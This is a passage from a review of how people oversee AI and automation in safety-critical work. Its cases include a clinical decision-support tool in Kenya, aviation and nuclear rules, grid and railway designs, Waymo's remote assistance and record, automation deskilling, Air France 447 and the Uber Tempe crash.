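At first, the clinicians ignored many of the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the AI silently for clinicians without access to the tool for comparison. In the early weeks, the share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians, and showed each one how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the others. With the same underlying AI model, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4 per cent, which could have been chance, to 13 per cent.

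Two patients died in cases covered by Penda's safety reports. One was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the AI had recommended oxygen in several red alerts. Alerts did not always appear at that early stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw these. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have the tool. The AI was running silently and raised red alerts that might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen them. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm.

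Ignoring fewer alerts does not always mean better judgement, though. The independent doctors found a meaningful diagnostic error in only 46 per cent of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis. A manager who pressed staff to clear every alert could reward them for following bad advice.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was a red alert also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent. They may have become better clinicians or may have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts. The study did not test how they performed after the tool was removed, and research on colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that doctors can lose skill after working with AI.

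### Did patients do better?

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published a randomised trial of the same tool in 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0 per cent).

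After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced failure. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It was also too small to show whether the tool prevented deaths. The researchers cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in events that rare.

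The records did improve, in that reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had the tool. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20 per cent of the alerts fully, followed 57 per cent in part and ignored 23 per cent. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in 28 per cent of cases.

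Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice, which may have weakened the effect. The earlier rollout had also ended only four days before the trial began, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that one Penda clinician credited AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. But we can't tell from one case how often this happens, or how often an alert distracts a clinician from something else.

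### Which designs went with benefit?

The table compares the main live studies and the NHS arbitration study by what people still had to judge and when they saw the AI's output.

| Study | Did a person judge every case? | When they saw the AI's view | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Yes | During the reading | Higher sensitivity with 44% fewer readings |
| PRAIM | Yes | "Normal" tags before reading; alerts after | 18% more cancers found, without randomisation |
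| AITIC | No | During the reading, for higher-risk scans | 15% more cancers found, but 15% more recalls |
| NHS arbitration | Yes | When settling a case | Non-inferior, but arbitrators dismissed many early warnings |
| AI Consult trial | Yes | After entering each part of the record | Better records; no proven fall in treatment failure |

The most convincing benefits came from using AI to direct radiologists' attention. In MASAI, radiologists spent less time on low-risk scans and still read the riskiest ones twice. AITIC saved more work by having no radiologist read the low-risk scans, but recalls increased. This increase shows that a programme also has to control what happens to the scans radiologists still read.

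Advice worked better when the person could act on it. In PRAIM, an alert marked a place on the image as the radiologist was about to clear it. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors once alerts arrived promptly and managers helped staff to use them. The NHS arbitrators had little reason to change their minds when a warning was correct but its mark was in the wrong place. An MRI scan can settle such a disagreement by giving the doctor information that neither she nor the AI had.

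These comparisons are tentative, because the studies also differed in their AI systems, patients and staff. None of the live studies randomised patients between two ways of using the same AI, so a hospital deciding whether to show radiologists the AI's marks before or after their own reading would still have to test both.

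## How are the models used in aircraft, control rooms and vehicles?

Outside medicine, much of the evidence on people working with AI comes from simulators and design studies. Driving is the exception, because driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads. The sectors also differ in how long a person has to act, from a second or two at the wheel to half an hour or more in a nuclear control room.

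### Europe's levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much they leave for a person to do. EASA (2026) set out the current levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The last column of the table is an inference from the definitions, since EASA does not sort its levels this way.

| Level | What the AI does | Closest model |
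|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | None |
| 1: assistance | Helps a person to take in information, analyse it or decide | Human-in-the-loop |
| 2A: cooperation | Decides or acts under human oversight, with tasks divided in advance | Human-on-the-loop |
| 2B: collaboration | Decides or acts under human oversight, with tasks that can change hands | Mixed-initiative |
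| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Human-on-the-loop, or no human role |

The distinction between cooperation and collaboration comes from guidance that EASA published in March 2024. In cooperation, the AI helps the person reach her own goal. It follows a fixed division of tasks and reports what it has done, and the two don't need a shared view of the situation. In collaboration, they work towards a shared goal, share their view of the situation, and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they go. Communication is therefore essential, and much more important than in cooperation.

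The guidance also distinguishes the tasks an AI could ever be given from the tasks it holds at a particular moment. Designers fix the set of possible tasks at both levels. The tasks the AI holds are fixed in advance at Level 2A but can change during the flight at Level 2B. A Level 2B system might control the flaps during the climb and hand control back later, but it could never take over a function that its designers had left out of the set.

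In EASA's example of collaboration, a pilot and an AI bring an aircraft down together. The AI manages the speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages the attitude and trim and doesn't touch the throttle. A task can pass from one to the other, but they cannot both hold it at once, which seems to rule out blended control. The tasks still affect each other. If the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up, and once the AI has closed the throttle and fully extended the airbrakes, it has no other way to slow the aircraft. Each therefore needs to know what the other is about to do.

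Level 2B still falls short of symbiotic teaming because the 2024 guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval.

These levels are not yet binding rules. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal to bring the EU's AI Act into aviation, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 is at an earlier stage. EASA (2026) released draft guidance on it in June, covering operations in which the person is somewhere else or not involved.

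### AI in the cockpit

Ryan describes a Level 1 tool from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, which was a finalist in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. The tool organises information for the crew, compares their options and flags uncertainties, and the pilot decides. It would suit a choice of where to divert with a sick passenger, when a crew may have several minutes to talk, but would be little help with a collision warning, which leaves only seconds. Reaching the final is not evidence of safety, since conference attendees chose the winners by vote.

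The approval of an AI tool may depend on who checks its work. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that a tool used by an aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool should meet standards that match the risk. An engineer who reads the AI's answer before looking for mistakes may be too influenced by it to check it independently, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were. EASA accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and advises regulators to ask whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

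### Conflict advice for air traffic controllers

AI can help air traffic controllers without telling them what to do. The air traffic examples in EASA's 2024 guidance include a system that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend, and tools for spacing aircraft as they approach a runway. Better predictions would help a controller find conflicts, but she would still choose how to resolve them.

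Advice on how to solve a conflict is harder to introduce because controllers often have their own way of solving it. Hilburn, Westin and Borst tested how much this matters in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014). They recorded how 16 experienced controllers solved conflicts in a simulator. Later they showed the controllers disguised versions of the same conflicts, with advice presented as automated. Some of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster, but still rejected some.

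Both kinds of advice came from qualified controllers, so a rejection did not necessarily mean that the advice was bad. The result suggests that controllers would accept a tool more readily if it learned their individual styles. But a tool that solves conflicts the way a controller does may also overlook what that controller overlooks, making it a weaker check on the controller's work. Acceptance and safety can also move in opposite directions, as they did in the simulator study of adaptive support described earlier.

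The time a controller has to decide depends on the task. For the two converging airliners, it was six minutes. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe the slower decision of when to split a region of airspace between more controllers or merge it again. A supervisor can plan for a military exercise one or two hours ahead, but has only minutes if a colleague falls ill. Supervisors have no integrated tool to support this decision and piece together information from several systems.

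The proposed AI would predict when a change is needed and display the new boundaries on a map. In the most cautious version, a supervisor examines each recommendation and can ask for an explanation. In another, the AI makes the change once the supervisor agrees. In the most automated version, the supervisor can only revise a change after the AI has made it, and by then a controller may already have too many aircraft to handle safely.

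Such systems may not be widely used for some time. The *Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU, the EU's air traffic research partnership, puts European air traffic management as a whole at automation level 0 in 2030.

### Power grids and the last time to decide

Mussi and colleagues wrote their paper with staff from grid operators in France and the Netherlands, railways in Germany and Switzerland, and Portugal's air traffic service. It sets out designs and requirements rather than results from trials.

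When a power line carries too much current, it heats up, expands and sags, and automatic equipment eventually disconnects it. Its load then shifts to other lines, which may also overload. Engineers can prevent this by switching connections, changing which power stations run, drawing on batteries or cutting demand. They now mostly think of a solution themselves and test it in a simulation. The proposed AI assistant would recommend solutions and learn from the engineers' responses, but the engineers would still decide what to do. This is a human-in-the-loop design with some of the adaptation that symbiotic teaming requires.

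Each possible action has a last time to decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose equipment will disconnect a line in 20 minutes. A gas-fired power station takes 15 minutes to increase its output, so the engineer must order the increase within 5 minutes. A battery responds in 2 minutes, so she has 18 minutes to decide to use it. If the AI takes 1 minute to make a recommendation and she takes 6 to check it, she finishes after 7 minutes. That is too late to use the power station, however good the recommendation was, but she can still use the battery if it stores enough energy.

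An engineer who saw only a list of recommendations ranked by cost might not notice that the first was about to expire, so the assistant should show how long each option remains open. Predicting the overload early may also help more than finding a slightly better remedy. With an hour's warning, the engineer could check both options carefully and still choose either.

Unlike many reviewers, grid engineers can test an AI's proposal in a simulation of the grid. A radiologist, for example, has to compare the AI's opinion of a scan with her own. The simulation is a good check on miscalculations, but a poor one on a bad weather forecast if both the simulation and the AI use that forecast.

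In *Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust* (2022), Marot and colleagues describe a competition in which AI agents controlled a simulated power grid and could warn an operator when they had little confidence in their own actions. Each alarm used up part of a limited budget that represented the operator's attention, so an agent that raised too many would be unable to raise one when it needed help. This form of deferral accounts for the expert's workload, which many of the earlier methods ignore. But the competition represented the operator only as a budget in the software, so the results cannot show how quickly a real engineer would understand an alarm or whether she would solve the problem.

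### Railways

Railway staff constantly revise timetables when trains are late, track is damaged or equipment breaks down. They can change a train's speed, route or platform, but a change that helps one station may cause delays far down the line. They may have to decide within minutes after an accident or technical failure, while a temporary obstruction may give them anything from minutes to a few hours.

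Mussi and colleagues describe two designs that railways are exploring. In the first, the AI monitors the trains, detects problems, chooses new schedules and puts them into effect. Supervisors are on the loop, but mainly before and after the AI acts. They adjust its settings, such as which trains have priority or how long a delay must be before it intervenes, and review its performance.

The second design is closer to mixed initiative. The person and the AI both monitor traffic, and either can propose a new schedule for the other to check. A dispatcher might reject the AI's plan because she knows a platform is crowded after a football match. The AI might show her that her own plan would, an hour later, leave two freight trains waiting for the same stretch of track.

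On modern railways, a separate signalling system normally prevents two trains from entering the same section of track, whatever the timetable requires, so a bad schedule usually causes delays rather than a collision. The first design would be far more dangerous if the AI controlled this protection too. Keeping the two separate lets a railway automate scheduling decisions that would be too risky to automate if each one directly affected safety.

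Researchers have mostly used simulated railways to test AI on its own. In the Flatland challenge, which began at the Swiss railway SBB, programs steer many trains through a simplified network while some break down. The winning entry in 2020 used conventional route-planning methods rather than learning by trial and error. That result matters to a railway choosing software, but it doesn't show how dispatchers work with AI.

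The designs in Mussi and colleagues' paper do not fit easily with its own safety advice. The paper calls a human in the loop essential to prevent critical failures and says final decisions should stay under human supervision. But in its most automated rail and airspace designs, the AI acts first and people adjust it later. The paper also acknowledges that it is still unclear how far human oversight is feasible. An operator could resolve some of this conflict by letting the AI act alone only where another system contains its mistakes, as signalling does for trains.

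### Where nuclear operators must act

Nuclear plants separate advice from action more strictly. Under long-standing US rules, only licensed operators may work the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. Any use of AI to adjust the power must therefore be human-in-the-loop: the AI may recommend lowering it, but a licensed operator has to do it.

In the fastest emergencies, no human is in the loop. If certain measurements pass their limits, a nuclear plant's protection system shuts down the reactor automatically. This system has traditionally used simple, fixed logic that engineers can test far more completely than a machine-learning model. Designers in several countries also follow a "thirty-minute rule", which requires the plant to cope with the accidents it was designed for without any operator action in the first half hour. This gives operators time to work out what has happened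 before they need to act, and advice from an AI could help them do so.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 plan for AI describes four possible levels of use: insight, collaboration, operation and full autonomy. People make the decisions at the first two levels, and machines make them at the other two. The nuclear regulator therefore uses "collaboration" for AI that only helps a person decide, whereas EASA uses it for Level 2B, where the AI can make decisions itself.

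In 2024 Pacific Gas & Electric announced an early use of generative AI at a US plant, a tool from Atomic Canyon that helps staff at Diablo Canyon search the plant's documents. Searching documents is a low-risk place to start because it does not involve the controls, but some risk remains. If a search returned an outdated maintenance procedure, the rule about who may work the controls would not stop a technician from following it. The technician would have to check that the document was current.

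### Driver assistance that a person must watch

Many new cars can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car in front. The driver must watch the road throughout and correct the car if it makes a mistake, so she is on the loop. She may have very little time to react, because a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 60 metres in two seconds.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that this kind of partial automation prevents crashes, but it has linked automatic emergency braking, combined with collision warnings, to about half as many crashes in which a car runs into the one in front. Partial automation requires a person to notice the rare mistakes of the system that is driving. Emergency braking instead gives the monitoring to a machine, which does not tire, while the person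 drives, much as AI Consult checked the work of clinicians in Kenya.

### Driverless cars that ask for guidance

People may still help a driverless car, even though nobody is at the wheel to take over. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, explained in 2024 that a car in a confusing situation can send a question to remote staff. The staff can answer, report that a lane is closed or suggest a path. The car's software stays in control throughout and determines how to use the information.

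Unlike a driver using lane-keeping, the remote worker does not watch one car continuously, so she is less likely to become bored. But she starts with no awareness of the situation and has to build it from the car's cameras after the question arrives. The arrangement resembles deferral, except that the car sends a request for information and continues to drive. It does not meet the stricter test for mixed initiative because responsibility for the driving does not pass to her.

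How long a remote operator has to respond depends on where the car can wait. A car stopped beside a blocked side street may be able to wait a minute for an answer. A car in a fast-moving freeway lane cannot safely stop there, so it needs to handle the problem itself or leave the road before waiting for an answer. The car also has to detect that it needs help. If it classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, it will not send remote staff a question.

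Waymo's cars recently had trouble with situations of this kind on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

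Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. But it had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed them from late July, and its corrections had not solved the problem. It continued to test on freeways, where its cars again had a specialist behind the wheel who could intervene at once. Its driverless service continued on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

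### Waymo's safety record

According to Sataua, Waymo calculates that in more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The reduction was 95 per cent for crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 93 per cent for injury crashes involving pedestrians.

A separate IIHS study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Driverless-car companies have to report minor bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the description of each crash and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported.

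Carrier Management (2026) reports that this left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles. If the rate for human drivers is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60 and 76 per cent, given chance variation in the number of crashes. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in another area.

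The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits. Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during the study, though 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be injured, which can lower the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. The second limit affects Waymo's 82 per cent figure more than the IIHS's 68 per cent, because the IIHS counted crashes whether or not anyone was injured.

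Deaths are harder to compare because human drivers in the US are involved in only a little over one death per 100 million miles on average, so about three would be expected in 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Fortune that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so the older miles may be of little use for judging the cars on the road today. Certifying a team that keeps adapting is difficult for the same reason.

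### Why the record does not show the value of remote help

Reimer stressed that people still do a good deal behind the scenes, and said of Waymo's service, "It is not autonomous driving." The 82 per cent figure compares human drivers with Waymo's whole service, including its software, sensors, maintenance, choice of routes and remote staff, so it does not isolate the effect of remote help.

Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, a reduction of 82 per cent. That figure doesn't show whether the remote staff prevented any crashes. Without them, the cars might have had 250 crashes, which would mean the staff prevented 70. The cars might also have had 180 without them, if a car that needed help would simply have stopped and the staff mainly kept traffic moving. Or they might have had 170, if some remote workers gave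 bad advice.

Comparing journeys in which the car requested help with those in which it didn't would not settle the question either. Cars request help when the road is confusing, so crashes might be more common on those journeys even if every answer was excellent. Engineers could run a fairer test by reconstructing moments when a car requested help in a simulator, then comparing what happened after the remote worker's answer with what the car would have done without one. On quiet streets, where waiting is safe, a company could also randomly vary whether the car first tries its own cautious solution or requests help immediately.

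### Comparing the sectors

The evidence in the table covers the uses described above. "Live" means real operations, and "simulation" means a laboratory or computer model.

| Sector and task | Model | Time the person has | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cockpit:** comparing options | Human-in-the-loop | Minutes for a choice such as a diversion | **Demonstration:** no measured effect on safety |
| **Air traffic:** conflict advice | Human-in-the-loop | A few minutes | **Simulation:** moderate on acceptance, weak on accidents |
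| **Air traffic:** dividing airspace | In or on the loop, depending on the version | Minutes to two hours | **Design only** |
| **Power grid:** relieving overloads | Human-in-the-loop | Until the last time to decide for each action | **Simulation:** weak, since software stood in for the operator |
| **Railway:** revising timetables | On the loop or mixed-initiative | Minutes to a few hours | **Simulation:** tests of AI alone, so weak on joint work |
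| **Nuclear:** advice to operators | Human-in-the-loop | Often at least 30 minutes in a design accident | **Rules and plant design:** no measured effect of AI advice |
| **Driving:** lane-keeping and distance control | Human-on-the-loop | Seconds | **Live:** little sign that it prevents crashes |
| **Driving:** driverless cars with remote guidance | Deferral, with the car still in control | As long as the car can safely wait | **Live:** strong on injury crashes in cities, weak on freeways and deaths, none on the separate effect of remote help |

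## What happens to attention and skill when people oversee reliable automation?

A driver using lane-keeping, a supervisor overseeing automatic train scheduling and a pilot on autopilot all have to watch a system that rarely fails and step in when it does. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people the hardest cases and removes the practice they need to handle them. Later laboratory studies of simple tasks broadly support her argument, but the evidence from professionals is more mixed.

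### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument has six steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance. The operator keeps whatever they could not work out how to automate.
2. This leaves the operator two jobs, watching the automation and taking over (or calling someone who can) when it goes wrong.
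3. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level. After a long period of only watching, she may make it swing around the target, as a beginner would. Her knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall.
4. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.
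5. Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.
6. The company automated the job because a computer does it better, so the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it.

When an operator takes over, something is usually wrong, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act.

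People quickly lose practice at a task as its automation becomes more reliable. Suppose an air traffic controller resolves 4,000 conflicts a year by hand. If a tool resolves all but one in 1,000, she handles four a year. If engineers then make the tool ten times as reliable, she handles one every two and a half years, and it will probably be difficult.

The sixth step is the least general because some answers are easier to check than to find. For example, a power-grid engineer can check an AI's proposal by simulating it. Bainbridge acknowledged that an operator could judge whether a computer's decisions were broadly acceptable. She also cited a study in which pilots with an autopilot reported planning less deeply in bad weather but more deeply when something was wrong with the aircraft, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

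Mica Endsley (2023), an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended the argument to AI. People struggle to understand an AI system, adapt to it and judge its reliability. Its limits and biases are also hard to see and can bias people's own decisions. Endsley added that AI was still not intelligent enough for many of its intended uses. That is true of far fewer tasks today, but more capable AI makes Bainbridge's problem worse because people get less practice and see fewer failures.

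### The trade-off in laboratory tasks

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task. Participants made decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The researchers thought this was mainly because automation had turned participants from active decision-makers into passive observers.

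More automation improves performance while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this wider pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder (*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*). The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which covered 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation.

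Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. A value of +1 means a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell every time.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
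| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 (could be chance) |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction rather than how large the effects were, so a control room can't use them to estimate how many seconds an operator would lose after a failure.

The harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. For the separation tool, this is the step from highlighting a conflict to recommending a clearance. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the second figure is much less certain than it looks. A plausible explanation is that people who still have to choose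 an action keep thinking about the situation, which prepares them to take over.

### Nuclear crews who did not show the trade-off

Most of the participants in those experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight crews followed procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer help. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close a second valve to contain the problem.

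More automation did not significantly affect crews' workload or how well they handled the fault, and their measured situation awareness improved. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes similar results from earlier nuclear simulations. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without any measurable harm after a failure, although most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed crews. In another, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with faults. The researchers looked for signs that operators had lost track of events but did not find the expected drop in performance.

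Wickens and colleagues argue that the study of licensed crews was not a proper test because the valve failed, not the computer system that guided the crews. A working aid, they say, might well help people deal with a broken valve. But automation often goes wrong when equipment it relies on fails, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX, which weakens their objection.

Their objection to the awareness measure is stronger. Operators rated how important various plant readings had been after each scenario, so a well-trained operator could answer correctly without having known, at the critical moment, whether a particular valve was open. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Because the study did not measure routine performance, it could not test both halves of the trade-off.

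The nuclear study also had only eight crews, so a simple comparison of two conditions would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.2 standard deviations or more. To compensate, the study added data from two more scenarios, which made the test much more sensitive, and still found no effect on response time or task performance.

The nuclear results are good evidence that the trade-off does not appear in every setting, but they do not show that professionals are immune to it. A nuclear crew has three people, detailed procedures and years of training, and often has more time than a laboratory participant. Jamieson and Skraaning take the stronger view, like Charles Perrow, that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. If they are right, more experiments with students would not settle what happens in a control room.

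Neither kind of study reproduces months of work without a failure. Participants usually encounter several failures in a session, and people tend to detect later ones better than the first. The nuclear crews faced a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so they had good reason to expect one by the second scenario. Both kinds of study may therefore underestimate how badly people respond to the first failure in a year.

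### Do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

A simulator session is also too short to show skills fading. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in real work at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after doctors began working with it.

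Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopy patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Patients in the later group were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Doctors may also have searched less carefully because they were busier. The study included 795 examinations from the period before AI and 1,382 from the period after, counting those with AI and leaving out the first 100 at each centre.

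Even if AI was the cause, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to searching less carefully and waiting for the AI to mark something, a habit that might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few to compare reliably.

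The result also suggests that trials may overstate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If the same doctors work both with and without AI during a trial, as they did in Poland, their detection rate without AI may be lower than it was before AI arrived. If it fell by 6.0 points, the gain over the earlier rate would be only about 2.1 points.

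A later Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no such loss. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), the researchers followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when the AI was off, while weaker doctors neither improved nor got worse. The study was also observational, and its team included developers of the AI system.

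A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection of high* (2026), suggests that AI may cause a different problem by distracting doctors with tiny growths that matter less. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. Chance does not easily explain these differences, but the study did not randomise patients, so those examined without AI may have been more likely to have serious disease.

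The results of the two studies therefore conflict on whether working with AI reduces detection when the AI is off. A hospital could test this more directly by randomly choosing which doctors get AI first, then comparing both groups with it off.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigator, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected.

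The readings were wrong for only about a minute. The standard procedure was to set a known nose angle and engine power until the readings recovered. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

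The accident fits Bainbridge's points about skill and an up-to-date picture better than her point about attention. The crew noticed immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, but the BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. They also had to take over without the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft, because losing the airspeed readings had switched it off.

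The cockpit made the problem harder to diagnose. The crew got no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. When the measured speed became very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning could then restart when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The co-pilots had never been trained for this task, so the accident cannot show that years of using autopilots had worn away their skills. It is closer to another of Bainbridge's concerns, that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

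### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat behind the wheel in an on-the-loop role.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept switching its classification of her between categories such as vehicle and bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it did not correctly predict her path. It detected that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. So the operator got an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

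The operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching automation. Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one, and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown whether they were watching the road.

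Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Switching the system off in effect left one person's attention as the only independent safeguard, in a job where attention predictably lapses.

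Findings on partly automated driving are less uniform. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Some also found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving.

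### Which costs arise in each model?

The table separates lapses of attention, difficulty taking over and loss of skill, because an arrangement that prevents one may not prevent the others.

| Model | Attention while the AI works | Taking over after a failure | Skill over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-in-the-loop** | Doctors in experiments accepted wrong advice | Worse in laboratory tasks when the AI recommends an action; no clear harm in nuclear simulators | Possible loss in Poland; none found in Japan |
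| **Human-on-the-loop** | Lapses, as in Tempe | Often slow or poor in laboratory tasks; fatal on flight 447 | Likely, but the cases here do not measure it |
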